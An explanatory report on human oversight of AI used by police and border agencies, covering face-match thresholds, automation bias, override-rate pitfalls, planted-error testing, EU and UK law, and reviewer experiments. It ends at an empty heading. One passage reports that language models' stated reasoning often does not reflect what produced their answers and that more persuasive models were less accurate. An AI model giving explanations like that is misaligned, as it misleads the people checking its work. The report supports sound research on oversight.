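# Human Oversight of AI in Policing and Border Control

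## What human oversight is and how it can be measured

Human oversight of AI means arrangements that let people monitor an AI system and reject, correct or stop what it does. Police forces and border agencies use AI to match faces, score people and places for risk, and pick out travellers for checks. Laws and policies on these systems usually require a person to review the output before anyone acts on it. This reviewer may be a specialist at a desk or a constable in the street with a few seconds to decide.

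An investigator might have a still from a shop's security camera and use software to compare the face in it with several hundred thousand custody photographs. The software shows one of the photographs beside the still as a possible match. The investigator can drop the lead, look for other evidence, or send someone to arrest the man in the photograph. The US Department of Justice (DOJ) advises American police to use such a result only as an investigative lead, never as the sole basis for an identification or for probable cause (the degree of suspicion that US law requires for an arrest). It also advises them to review the top candidates by hand before focusing on one. The advice does not cover how well the investigator can judge whether the two faces belong to the same person, or how anyone else could check this.

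### How a face search works

In retrospective facial recognition, police compare a still, called the probe image, with a gallery of stored photographs after the event. In live facial recognition, the system compares people on camera with a gallery as they walk past. Police call this gallery a watchlist and the person who reviews the matches an operator.

Either way, the software finds the face in the probe image, crops and straightens it, and turns it into a string of numbers called a template. It then compares this template with the template of each face in the gallery and gives each comparison a similarity score. Finally, it sorts the gallery by score and keeps the top few, or the top two hundred, as the candidate list.

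*Facial Recognition Technology* (US National Academies, 2024) warns that a similarity score is neither a probability nor a "percentage match". Each developer uses its own scale, often 0 to 1 or 0 to 100 but in one case 0 to 19,000, and no standard governs what the values mean. An officer who reads 0.93 as "93% certain" has no basis for that figure, and the report notes that such misreadings can bias the human check. A low score is ambiguous because a blurred photograph of the right person can score as low as a sharp photograph of a stranger.

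Face recognition software also works from less detail than a person can use. It typically shrinks the face to between 112 and 256 pixels across, which is too coarse to show skin pores or single hairs. A reviewer with the original photographs can look for scars and moles, and a mark that appears in only one picture may be enough to rule a candidate out. So a human check can help even where the software is better at matching faces overall, provided the reviewer gets the full-size pictures.

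Passport gates do a simpler job than the investigator's search. The gate compares the traveller with the one photograph in the passport, a one-to-one check that the National Academies put as the question "is this person who they say they are?" The investigator's search is one-to-many and is used to identify an unknown person. Every extra face in the gallery adds another chance of a false match. Suppose a program confuses two strangers once in a million comparisons. An impostor at the gate then has a one-in-a-million chance of passing. The same program at the same setting, run against 12 million photographs, would return about twelve strangers per search, though this figure is only a guide because some search programs take short cuts instead of comparing every pair. One-to-many searches therefore need a stricter threshold to give the same protection, as *Detection of false positives by human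 reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) points out.

The threshold is the similarity score above which facial recognition software reports a match. Raising it reduces false matches, in which the software matches two different people, but increases missed matches. The UK National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured this trade-off in the software that British police use to search the Police National Database. Researchers built a gallery of about 180,000 photographs, then ran 3,513 searches for people in it and 3,914 for people who were not.

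| Threshold | Searches that missed a person who was in the gallery | Searches for an absent person that gave a false match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

False match rates differed widely between groups, which the averages don't show. At a match threshold of 0.80, searches for people who weren't in the database gave a false match 0.04% of the time for white people and 9.9% for Black women.

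Criminal investigators usually set no similarity threshold, according to the National Academies, because they would rather have a weak lead than none. Without a threshold, the program always returns a top candidate, even if nobody in the gallery closely resembles the person in the probe image. If that person is in the gallery and the picture is good, the top candidate is very likely right. In the National Physical Laboratory tests, it was right in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But if the person is absent, the reviewer sees a list that looks much the same, even though every face on it is wrong.

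Poor photographs make the right person harder to find. The National Academies committee reports that when programs searched a gallery of 12 million for the person in one badly blurred photograph, one ranked the right person 16th and another ranked the same person 42nd, so a reviewer would have to rule out 15 or 41 other people first. Programs can also confuse relatives. When testers searched 12 million photographs for a woman whose sister was among them, every program ranked the sister first.

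### Risk scores and traveller screening

A risk score is a number, or a band such as "low" or "high", that a statistical model computes from recorded facts such as earlier reports to the police, age, past convictions and answers to a questionnaire. It estimates how likely an event is within a set period, such as a new assault by the same man or a burglary in the same few streets. The reviewer has nothing to compare the score with directly, and nobody can tell on the day whether it is right. If a model gives a hundred people a 20% risk and twenty of them go on to offend, its estimate was accurate for the group, but the police could not have known from the score which twenty would offend. Police action also makes the scores harder to check afterwards, because an assault that officers prevented looks like a false alarm in the records.

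Automated traveller screening systems check data that airlines and travellers supply before a journey, such as names, passport numbers and routes, against lists of wanted people and stolen documents. Some systems also check the data against rules describing patterns that analysts regard as suspicious. A traveller or case that the system flags for attention is called a hit. A hit from a list resembles a face match, because an officer can check whether the two records concern the same person. When a hit comes from a rule, the traveller does fit the pattern, and the officer has to judge whether that is a reason for suspicion.

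### Three positions for the overseer

The investigator comparing the two faces must approve each decision before it takes effect. Engineers call this a human in the loop, although *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the phrase for any set-up in which people take an active part in a system's operation, including labelling its data.

An officer watching a row of automatic passport gates steps in only when something looks wrong. The gates open by themselves, so if the officer does nothing, the machine's decision stands. An auditor, inspector or senior officer can instead review months of results and change the match threshold, retrain staff or withdraw the system. Only someone reviewing many cases can see that false matches fall mostly on one group, but this review comes too late to prevent arrests already made.

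All three jobs combine knowing and acting, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring covers the overseer's awareness of what the system is doing and what could go wrong, and intervention covers the power and means to stop or change the system. An agency may provide only one of these, leaving an officer able to see that a match is wrong but unable to override it, or able to override it but with no way to tell that it is wrong.

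### Time, information, competence and authority

Oversight is meaningful when the people who carry it out have the time, information, competence and authority to change the outcome, and do change it when the system is wrong.

Agencies under pressure find reviewers' time easier to cut than the other conditions for effective oversight. People need to find cues to spot a bad output, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists insufficient presentation time, badly designed screens and gaps in training among the things that stop them. Spending too long at the screen may also worsen performance. European Union rules let airport staff inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch to prevent such a decline, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over that period.

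Information means the original photographs, some explanation of how the candidate came up, and the facts of the case. It also includes independent evidence, which links the person to the offence without relying on the software's match, such as a fingerprint from the scene. A second officer's opinion that the two faces look alike is not independent, because it relies on the same two photographs that the software matched for their similarity.

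Competence in comparing strangers' faces is harder to secure than it sounds, because it is a different skill from recognising a friend. Forensic examiners learn to compare faces feature by feature rather than trust their overall impression. Edakoth and colleagues observe that many organisations give the job to staff who have no formal training in this method or too little time to use it. Even so, the untrained volunteers in their experiment rejected about four in five of the most difficult false matches. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) found inconsistent evidence for both training reviewers and showing them a confidence score.

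Authority is the ability to intervene in ways that affect the system's processes and outputs, which *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) calls causal power. Much of it depends on small administrative details. If a reviewer must write a paragraph to reject a match but only press a key to accept it, or must answer to a superior for every suspect let go but not for mistaken arrests, the authority exists mainly on paper. Poor working conditions also reduce motivation and attention, so a reviewer can have every formal power and rarely use it.

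### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. The classic demonstration is a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who had volunteers monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a highly reliable but imperfect computer aid that watched the instruments and recommended actions. The volunteers with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and other, fully accurate instruments contradicted them.

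Both errors have counterparts in police and border work. An officer at a passport gate may overlook an impostor because the gate's light stayed green. An investigator may arrest a man the system has matched to a suspect, even though his height is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people agree with an AI system more often if they see its decision before forming their own. This probably matters here too, because a match notice always comes before the officer's own judgment.

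Reviewers also reject correct outputs. Edakoth and colleagues cite earlier studies in which these rejections lowered the joint performance of person and program, especially with poor images. A test of oversight therefore has to count correct outputs that reviewers reject as well as wrong ones they accept.

### Why an override rate proves little

Agencies that publish anything about their reviewers tend to publish the override rate, which is the share of all outputs that reviewers reject or change. Oversight can also be measured by the error detection rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject, and by review time, which is the time between when an output appears and when the reviewer decides.

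Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and the reviewer rejects 50. The override rate is 5%. The table shows three of the many ways this can happen.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Error detection rate | Wrong outputs among the 950 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects only real errors | 50 | 0 | 50% | 50 (5.3%) |
| Rejects at random | 5 | 45 | 5% | 95 (10.0%) |
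| Rejects only correct outputs | 0 | 50 | 0% | 100 (10.5%) |

The best of these reviewers cuts the share of errors among the accepted outputs by nearly half. The one who rejects at random leaves it at one in ten, the same as with no review, and the last raises it slightly. For all three, an annual report would show that staff overrode the system in 5% of cases.

The algebra shows why. Write *w* for the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* for the error detection rate and *f* for the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. Then

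override rate = *w* × *d* + (1 − *w*) × *f*

If reviewers override 5% of outputs and 10% of outputs are wrong (*w* = 10%), the share of errors they catch is *d* = 0.5 − 9*f*, where *f* is the share of correct outputs they wrongly reject. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 1% of correct outputs has caught 41% of the errors, and one who wrongly rejects 5% has caught 5% of them. The override rate alone can't be used to tell these reviewers apart. If *w* is known from another source, the override rate does limit how many errors reviewers could have caught, because they can't catch more errors than the number of outputs they reject. Reviewers who override 0.5% of outputs when 10% are wrong have caught at most one error in twenty. But if the system errs only once in 200 cases, the same 0.5% could mean that reviewers caught every error. High override rates are just as hard to interpret, because they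 may come from an alert reviewer, a careless one or a bad system.

To measure how well its reviewers perform, an agency must therefore identify wrong outputs independently of them. It can have a second examiner, who does not know the first decision, check a random sample. The sample must include accepted outputs as well as rejected ones, because all the errors that reviewers missed are among the accepted outputs. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists the reasons for each rejection, the time spent, staff training and the handling of exceptions among the items to verify. It adds that auditors should read individual cases alongside the figures, since a high correction rate does not by itself show good oversight. Review time is useful mainly for identifying reviews that were too short. Two seconds is not enough to compare two faces feature by feature, but a reviewer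 who takes two minutes may have been doing something else for part of that time.

### Testing with planted errors

Audits are slow, and they yield few cases to learn from when errors are rare. Rare errors are also harder for reviewers to catch. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people are more likely to miss something they are searching for when it seldom appears, which is called the target prevalence effect. Software that makes fewer errors can therefore make its reviewers worse at catching those that remain.

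Airports have long faced this problem with baggage, because almost no passenger carries a bomb. They address it with threat image projection, in which a computer inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The idea is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace its principles to psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

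Screeners get no warning and press a button when they suspect a threat. If the threat was fictional, a message says so at once and they look at the bag again without it. If they miss a fictional threat, a message shows them what they missed. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), in the version that applied in the UK in January 2023, requires screeners to log in under a unique identifier, requires the system to be able to keep each person's results for at least 12 months, and allows only authorised staff to access the settings.

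The reliability of such a test depends on the number of trials. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, to measure how consistently the scores separated good screeners from weak ones. About 100 planted images per person gave a reliability of 0.7 (on a scale where 0 is pure chance and 1 is perfect consistency), which is adequate for comparing groups. The paper recommends at least 0.8 for decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, and reaching that level took 214 images on average. The test became less informative as scores rose over the years, because nearly all screeners caught nearly all the images and their scores differed little.

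The researchers also compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did well on planted images also did better in these tests, so the method measures real detection skill, but it overstates how much screeners catch. Screeners found 79% of the smuggled items, a lower share than of the planted ones.

Part of the reason may be that some planted images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, estimate that about one in six do, usually because the threat lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. They tested 83 screeners and calculated that without misaligned images the miss rate at the airport would have been slightly higher, at 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

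The same method could test people who review face matches. An agency would take pairs of photographs that show different people but that the software scores as a match, add them to the ordinary queue, and count how many the reviewer rejects. Suitable pairs are easy to find. Edakoth and colleagues drew theirs from nearly nine million comparisons among some 2,000 people, picking the pairs of strangers that commercial programs scored as most alike. The airport test would need two changes. The screeners in the study by Buser and colleagues had no suggestion to defer to, because their machines had no automatic explosive detection. A test for automation bias must show the planted pair with the usual match notice and score. The airport system also recorded no usable figures on false alarms, so the agency would need to plant true matches as well. Otherwise, a reviewer could score 100% by rejecting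 everything.

The practical obstacle is showing each reviewer enough planted matches to assess them individually. At the airport, planted images made up about 3% of the flow. At that rate, a reviewer who handles 20 face matches a shift would need more than 170 shifts to see 100 planted ones, so a small unit could measure its staff as a group long before it could assess any one of them. The feedback message also has to arrive before anyone acts on a planted match, since a test that leads to a real arrest is worse than no test.

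This method works less well for risk scores, because planting an error requires knowing the right answer. An agency can still plant a faulty file and see whether the reviewer notices. For example, the data behind the score could omit a past conviction that appears in the attached papers.

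## What the law requires, and the objection that people cannot do it

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of every AI system it classes as high-risk. High-risk uses include much police and border work, such as remote face recognition and many systems that score people for risk. The Act bans a few other uses, such as some kinds of crime prediction. It divides duties for high-risk systems between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it, such as a police force that buys face recognition software.

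### What overseers must be able to do

Under Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

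So far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the system must reach the deployer in a form that enables overseers to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations to people who then decide
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
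- halt it safely with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors that overseers must catch. It governs what the provider makes possible, so a product could comply even if the officers using it hardly ever rejected a wrong match. The wording on automation bias requires very little, since an officer can know about the bias and still accept the system's output.

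### Two people for a face match

Paragraph 5 of the Article has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes live and retrospective facial recognition. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover one-to-one checks at passport gates.

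Recital 73, part of the preamble that guides courts in reading the Act, makes the rule easier to satisfy. The two people may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it could be enough for the system to record both verifications automatically in its logs.

On this reading, an investigator who runs a search and a colleague could comply by each pressing a key. The log would record that two people confirmed the match, but not whether the colleague studied the photographs or had already heard the investigator's opinion. The value of a second reviewer depends heavily on whether the two judge independently.

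The rule also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate there. A police chief who is short of staff can't waive the rule without such a law. Police forces and border agencies are the most obvious users of remote face recognition, so the exception could remove the second reviewer from most of the searches that can end in an arrest or a refusal of entry. The rest of Article 14 would still apply to those searches.

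### The deployer's duties

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. These terms match three of the four conditions for meaningful oversight fairly well, if "support" includes information. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions the fourth condition, time. Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, so a force largely decides how many matches one officer must review in a shift.

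A separate duty for all users of AI became weaker in 2026. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Under the amended text, they must take measures to support that understanding but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The requirement for trained overseers of high-risk systems remains.

Article 26 has extra rules for police who use retrospective facial recognition to look for a suspect or a convicted person. They must request authorisation within 48 hours from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and subject to court review. They do not need authorisation when they use the system to first identify a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts linked to the offence. This exception would probably cover the investigator with a still from a shop's camera. In all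 cases, police may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output.

Police must also document each use in the case file and report their use annually to the data protection and market surveillance authorities, leaving out sensitive operational data. Article 26 does not require these reports to state how many matches reviewers rejected or how many of the rejected matches were wrong.

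### When the duties apply

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, Article 14 does not bind any police force or border agency.

| System | Date by which the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| New systems for the listed high-risk uses, including those in policing and border control | 2 December 2027 |
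| Systems for public authorities already on the market or in service before that date, if their design does not change significantly | 2 August 2030 |
| AI components of the EU's large databases, if on the market or in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

The large databases include the Schengen Information System, which holds alerts on wanted and missing people, and the Entry/Exit System, which records the border crossings of visitors from outside the EU. Article 111 of the Act sets their compliance date, and the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, lists the same date after the Omnibus.

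The grace period for public authorities is broader than it looks because it applies to a product's type and model, not to each copy. If a company first sold a face recognition program in 2026, a police force could buy the same program in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply, provided the design had not changed significantly.

### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Older data protection law limits what police may automate. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, much as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does for other organisations. National or EU law can authorise such decisions if it provides safeguards, including the right to have a person intervene. EU law on air passenger data also requires staff to review each automated match.

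A rule of this kind applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated, so if any officer looks at the output before acting, a force can argue that the rule doesn't apply.

The UK has tried to close this gap by changing the test. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act added this test to the UK's version of the GDPR and, for police, to the *Data Protection Act 2018*. The new sections of the 2018 Act took full effect on 5 February 2026 and replaced a section headed "Right not to be subject to automated decision-making".

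The new police rules cover significant decisions, meaning those with an adverse legal effect on a person or a similarly serious adverse effect. Police may not make a solely automated significant decision using sensitive data, which includes biometric data used to identify someone, unless the person has explicitly consented or the law requires or authorises the decision. They may make one using other personal data if they inform the person and allow them to comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. A risk score calculated from ordinary crime records could fall under this less restrictive rule.

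Police can also skip those safeguards where necessary, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation or to protect public security. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The human check therefore comes after the decision, when the person may already have suffered the consequences.

The statute does not define "meaningful". It requires whoever applies the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, as in a risk score. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations declaring that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A future government could therefore declare that a quick glance at a screen is, or is not, enough for a particular type of decision.

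The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has begun to clarify what counts as real involvement. In *Meaningful human involvement*, which concerns recruitment, the ICO asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. A token gesture or "rubber stamp" is not enough. An officer who confirms every match because the sergeant expects it would fail this test, even if the screen had an override button.

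Where the human check happens in the process also matters. *What is ADM?* (2026), part of the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making, warns organisations that if they misidentify the decision, they may also misjudge whether a person was involved at the right point. In its example, hospital software sorts arriving patients by urgency, and the sorting is itself an automated decision if no one is meaningfully involved in it. By the same reasoning, if software ranks crime reports and officers read only the top fifty, the ranking is arguably an automated decision about the rest.

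The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a consultation draft issued on 31 March, covers only the UK GDPR and directs police to a separate guide. But the statutory test has the same wording for police. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence of "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement" among organisations already applying the test.

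### Green's objection

All these rules assume that a competent person with enough authority will catch a useful share of the machine's mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) argues that this assumption is mostly false. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

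The argument runs in four steps:

1. Governments treat human oversight as a reason to allow algorithms in decisions that can seriously harm people.
2. People cannot reliably provide the oversight that these policies call for.
3. The policies therefore give flawed algorithms legitimacy without fixing what is wrong with them.
4. When an algorithm does harm, its vendor and the agency that bought it can shift the blame to the official who was supposed to catch the error.

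Green supports the claim about governments with two American court cases. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both allowed judges to consult risk scores when sentencing, reasoning that the judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them. The Wisconsin court acknowledged that the score was imperfect. Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, similarly answered criticism of a child welfare algorithm by pointing out that supervisors had full discretion over its recommendations.

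The argument depends mainly on the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms effectively. Green cites research on automation bias and experiments in which people followed bad algorithmic advice and rejected good advice. In the field, police in London judged live face matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often depart from risk scores, usually to detain people whom the algorithm recommended releasing. They are also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

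This evidence is strong against the idea that adding a person automatically makes a system safer, but weaker as proof that people can't oversee any system. The judges' decisions are hard to score as right or wrong because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Green also mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. In the face comparison experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, untrained volunteers rejected about four in five of the most difficult false matches. Their checks were still useful, although the remaining one in five is a lot if each can lead to an arrest.

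Green's criticism also applies to the seven policies that ask for meaningful oversight, none of which defined the term precisely. Between them they suggested that overseers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on its advice. Green argues that most officials in high-stakes work can already disagree and often do so badly, and that the other conditions are either very hard to achieve or unlikely to improve decisions. The same objection applies to the ICO's 2025 test in the UK, which asks whether a person has influence, authority and competence, because a reviewer could have all three and still miss most false matches.

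The step from poor oversight to false legitimacy is harder to prove. The court cases show that judges' discretion was used to justify risk scores, but not that the courts would have barred the scores without it. The AI Act also partly answers the objection, because providers must meet requirements on data, accuracy, robustness and risk management, and Article 14 is aimed especially at the risks that remain. Whether this is enough to answer Green depends on how well authorities enforce those other requirements. The objection still applies if a force buys inaccurate software and points to its reviewers as the safeguard.

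Human oversight can shift responsibility for a wrong risk score onto the person using it. In a manual for the American risk score COMPAS, its developer, Northpointe, acknowledged that the score could be wrong and advised agencies to encourage staff to override it where appropriate. This is sensible advice, but it makes a probation officer who accepts a wrong score appear personally at fault, even if the officer had no practical way to detect the error.

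### Oversight by institutions

Green proposes making agencies justify an algorithm in two stages before they use it. The proposal would not remove the human reviewer or ban government algorithms altogether.

An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. If the tool violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a human reviewer. The agency would also have to produce evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then publish its justification, and could adopt the tool only after public review and democratic approval.

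This would require a police force buying face recognition to test whether its own officers can reject false matches before they use the software on suspects. At present, the force can buy the software, tell officers to check the results, and later learn about their mistakes from complaints and lawsuits.

The proposal requires somebody to run the tests and an approving body with enough expertise to tell a good study from a poor one. A city council that wants face recognition for political reasons could also approve a weak justification. Still, critics can check far more in a published claim about error detection than in a promise that "a human makes the final decision."

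Another reply is that Green is too pessimistic about tools with a narrow task. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) calls oversight of such tools "workable". A risk model produces a score whose accuracy researchers have measured, and the officer contributes knowledge of the case that the model lacks. The officer only has to judge whether the score makes sense in context, not check the model's calculations.

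This describes a good division of labour, but it does not show that officers carry it out well, and Green's evidence from the courts suggests that many do not. The division also fits face recognition imperfectly, because a reviewer who compares two faces repeats part of the software's task. The check is practical because the software has already searched hundreds of thousands of photographs and the reviewer needs to examine only a few.

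### When checking means doing the work again

Relins and Birks, who study policing at the University of Leeds, are much more worried about general-purpose AI. They mean tools built on large language models, which can attempt almost any task a user describes in words. Police are being encouraged to use them to draft reports, sort incoming demand and summarise intelligence.

Suppose an analyst asks such a tool to summarise a 300-page case file and identify the main risks to a child, and it produces several paragraphs of fluent analysis. The analyst can check that analysis only by already knowing what a correct one would contain, in which case the tool wasn't needed, or by reading the file, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

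Relins and Birks conclude that an agency can't have both the full time saving and meaningful oversight, because staff save less time the more carefully they check. An explanation from the tool may not help, since research has found that the reasoning a language model gives often does not reflect what produced its answer. Good prose is also a problem, and Relins and Birks cite experiments with nearly 77,000 people in which methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

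The conflict is real, but its size depends on the kind of error. If the summary states that a neighbour called the police on 4 March and gives the page number, an analyst can check this in seconds. If it leaves out a second call recorded on page 212, only someone who reads the file will find the omission. Invented facts therefore take much less time to catch than omissions, but an omission can be just as dangerous in a child protection case.

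A force could also have analysts summarise a random sample of files without seeing the tool's version, then compare the summaries. That would keep most of the time saving and give an estimate of how often the tool goes wrong, but it would not help a child whose file was not in the sample.

It is also hard to limit close checking to high-stakes uses. Relins and Birks point out that a summary of an incident report may seem like routine paperwork until a supervisor uses it to decide whether to escalate a case. They recommend that police prefer narrow tools where these can do the job, and pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have tested it on specific police tasks and an independent regulator has judged the evidence good enough. They rely on argument and research from other settings, not a trial with police reviewers, so how much checking real analysts would need is still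 unknown.

### Checklists and experiments

Even for narrow tools, an authority enforcing Article 14 will need a way to decide whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches.

One approach is a checklist. An auditor would ask whether the overseer has been trained on the system's limits and told about automation bias, and whether the system has a stop button. This is cheap, and auditors already know how to do it. But a force could satisfy every item while its reviewers accept nearly every false match. The list could also grow without end, because an auditor might reasonably add items on eyesight, shift length, screen design and much else.

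The other approach is to test the people who will oversee the system. Researchers would have them monitor it for a set period and record whether they notice wrong outputs, step in when they should, and override correctly. Researchers could also compare designs, such as two ways of explaining a match. Such a study measures the effective oversight that Article 14 is meant to secure, and Langer and colleagues cite Green in support of this approach.

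Experiments cost more, need people trained in psychology or a related field, and produce results that may not transfer from one setting to another. A result for specialists who examine photographs at a desk is weak evidence about constables who have to decide in the street. Some goals are also hard to test because there is no agreed right answer. Researchers can establish whether two photographs show the same person, but fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once.

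Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by requiring an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. For face recognition, there is good reason to test reviewers routinely, even when the checklist shows no problems, because a force could plant false matches in their ordinary work at a lower cost than running a separate study.

Langer and colleagues warn that without a concrete standard, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could defend whatever it had done as the best option available. Standards bodies are still working on the details. They will also have to decide how often to repeat a test, because a software update can change which errors reach the reviewers, and staff turnover can affect how many they catch.

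## How well people catch face recognition errors in experiments

Psychologists test face matching by showing people two photographs and asking whether both show the same person. The researchers know the answer, so they can count mistakes, which police forces can rarely do in their own cases. People who don't know the faces average 70% to 90% correct on standard tests, according to Carragher and Hancock's *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (2022; AFRS stands for automated facial recognition system). Checking matches made by face recognition software is harder, because when the software matches two different people, it has selected them for their resemblance.

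### False matches from commercial software

Edakoth and colleagues built an experiment from such pairs, with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. For each of four commercial programs, they calculated the thresholds at which it would falsely match one pair of strangers in 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million. From each of the three ranges between these thresholds, they took the three pairs of strangers that the program scored highest, leaving out twins.

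Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged 12 pairs of face photos from one program. Nine pairs showed two different people, and three showed the same person on different days. Volunteers answered on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that the people were different to absolutely certain that they were the same. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as a rejection.

| Range of false matches | How often the program confuses strangers at these thresholds | False matches that reviewers accepted | Error detection rate |
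|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 91.5% |
| Middle | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | about 90% |
| Strictest | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 79% |

Reviewers caught most false matches in every range, but they recognised only 67% of the true ones. Suppose a program sends a reviewer 1,000 matches, of which 100 are wrong and come from the strictest range. At these rates, the reviewer would accept 21 of the wrong matches and 603 of the 900 correct ones. The share of errors would fall from 10% among the matches sent to 3.4% among those accepted, but the reviewer would miss about 300 correct matches. The true pairs were chosen to be difficult, so reviewers would probably miss fewer in ordinary work.

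In the strictest range, reviewers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two programs, 24% from another and 29% from the fourth, although all four were about equally accurate. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that agencies consider this difference when they choose software. This is sensible, but each percentage is based on three pairs of faces, and the ranking might change with three other pairs. A force would need a much larger test before choosing a supplier on this basis.

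These reviewers worked in easier conditions than they would in a police office. The photographs were sharp and evenly lit, and everyone faced the camera. There was no time limit, and most people finished the 12 pairs within ten minutes. Nobody told them that software had already matched the faces. But the pairs of strangers were the hardest in each range, so reviewers would probably catch a larger share of ordinary false matches. The reviewers may also have got used to answering "different", because three-quarters of the pairs showed strangers. That would have raised their error detection rate and lowered their score on true matches.

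### What a stricter threshold changes

Loosening the threshold to make the reviewer's job easier would be a mistake, despite these figures. Suppose the software makes ten million comparisons between strangers. The table applies the experiment's acceptance rates to the false matches in each range. Edakoth and colleagues did not test pairs above the one-in-a-million threshold, so the table uses the worst case, in which reviewers accept all ten false matches above it.

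| Software confuses strangers once in | False matches sent to the reviewer | False matches the reviewer accepts | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 comparisons | 10,000 | about 880 | 9% |
| 10,000 comparisons | 1,000 | about 120 | 12% |
| 100,000 comparisons | 100 | about 29 | 29% |

Moving from the loosest setting to the strictest cuts the errors that get past both the software and the reviewer from about 880 to about 29. The reviewer's error detection rate also falls, from 91% to 71%, because the errors that still reach the reviewer are harder to catch. An agency that tracked only this rate would wrongly conclude that the stricter setting was less safe. The stricter setting also misses more matches.

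The false matches that a reviewer misses are the closest lookalikes, so a victim or a second detective who sees the two photographs may find the match just as convincing as the reviewer did.

### When the reviewer sees the software's verdict

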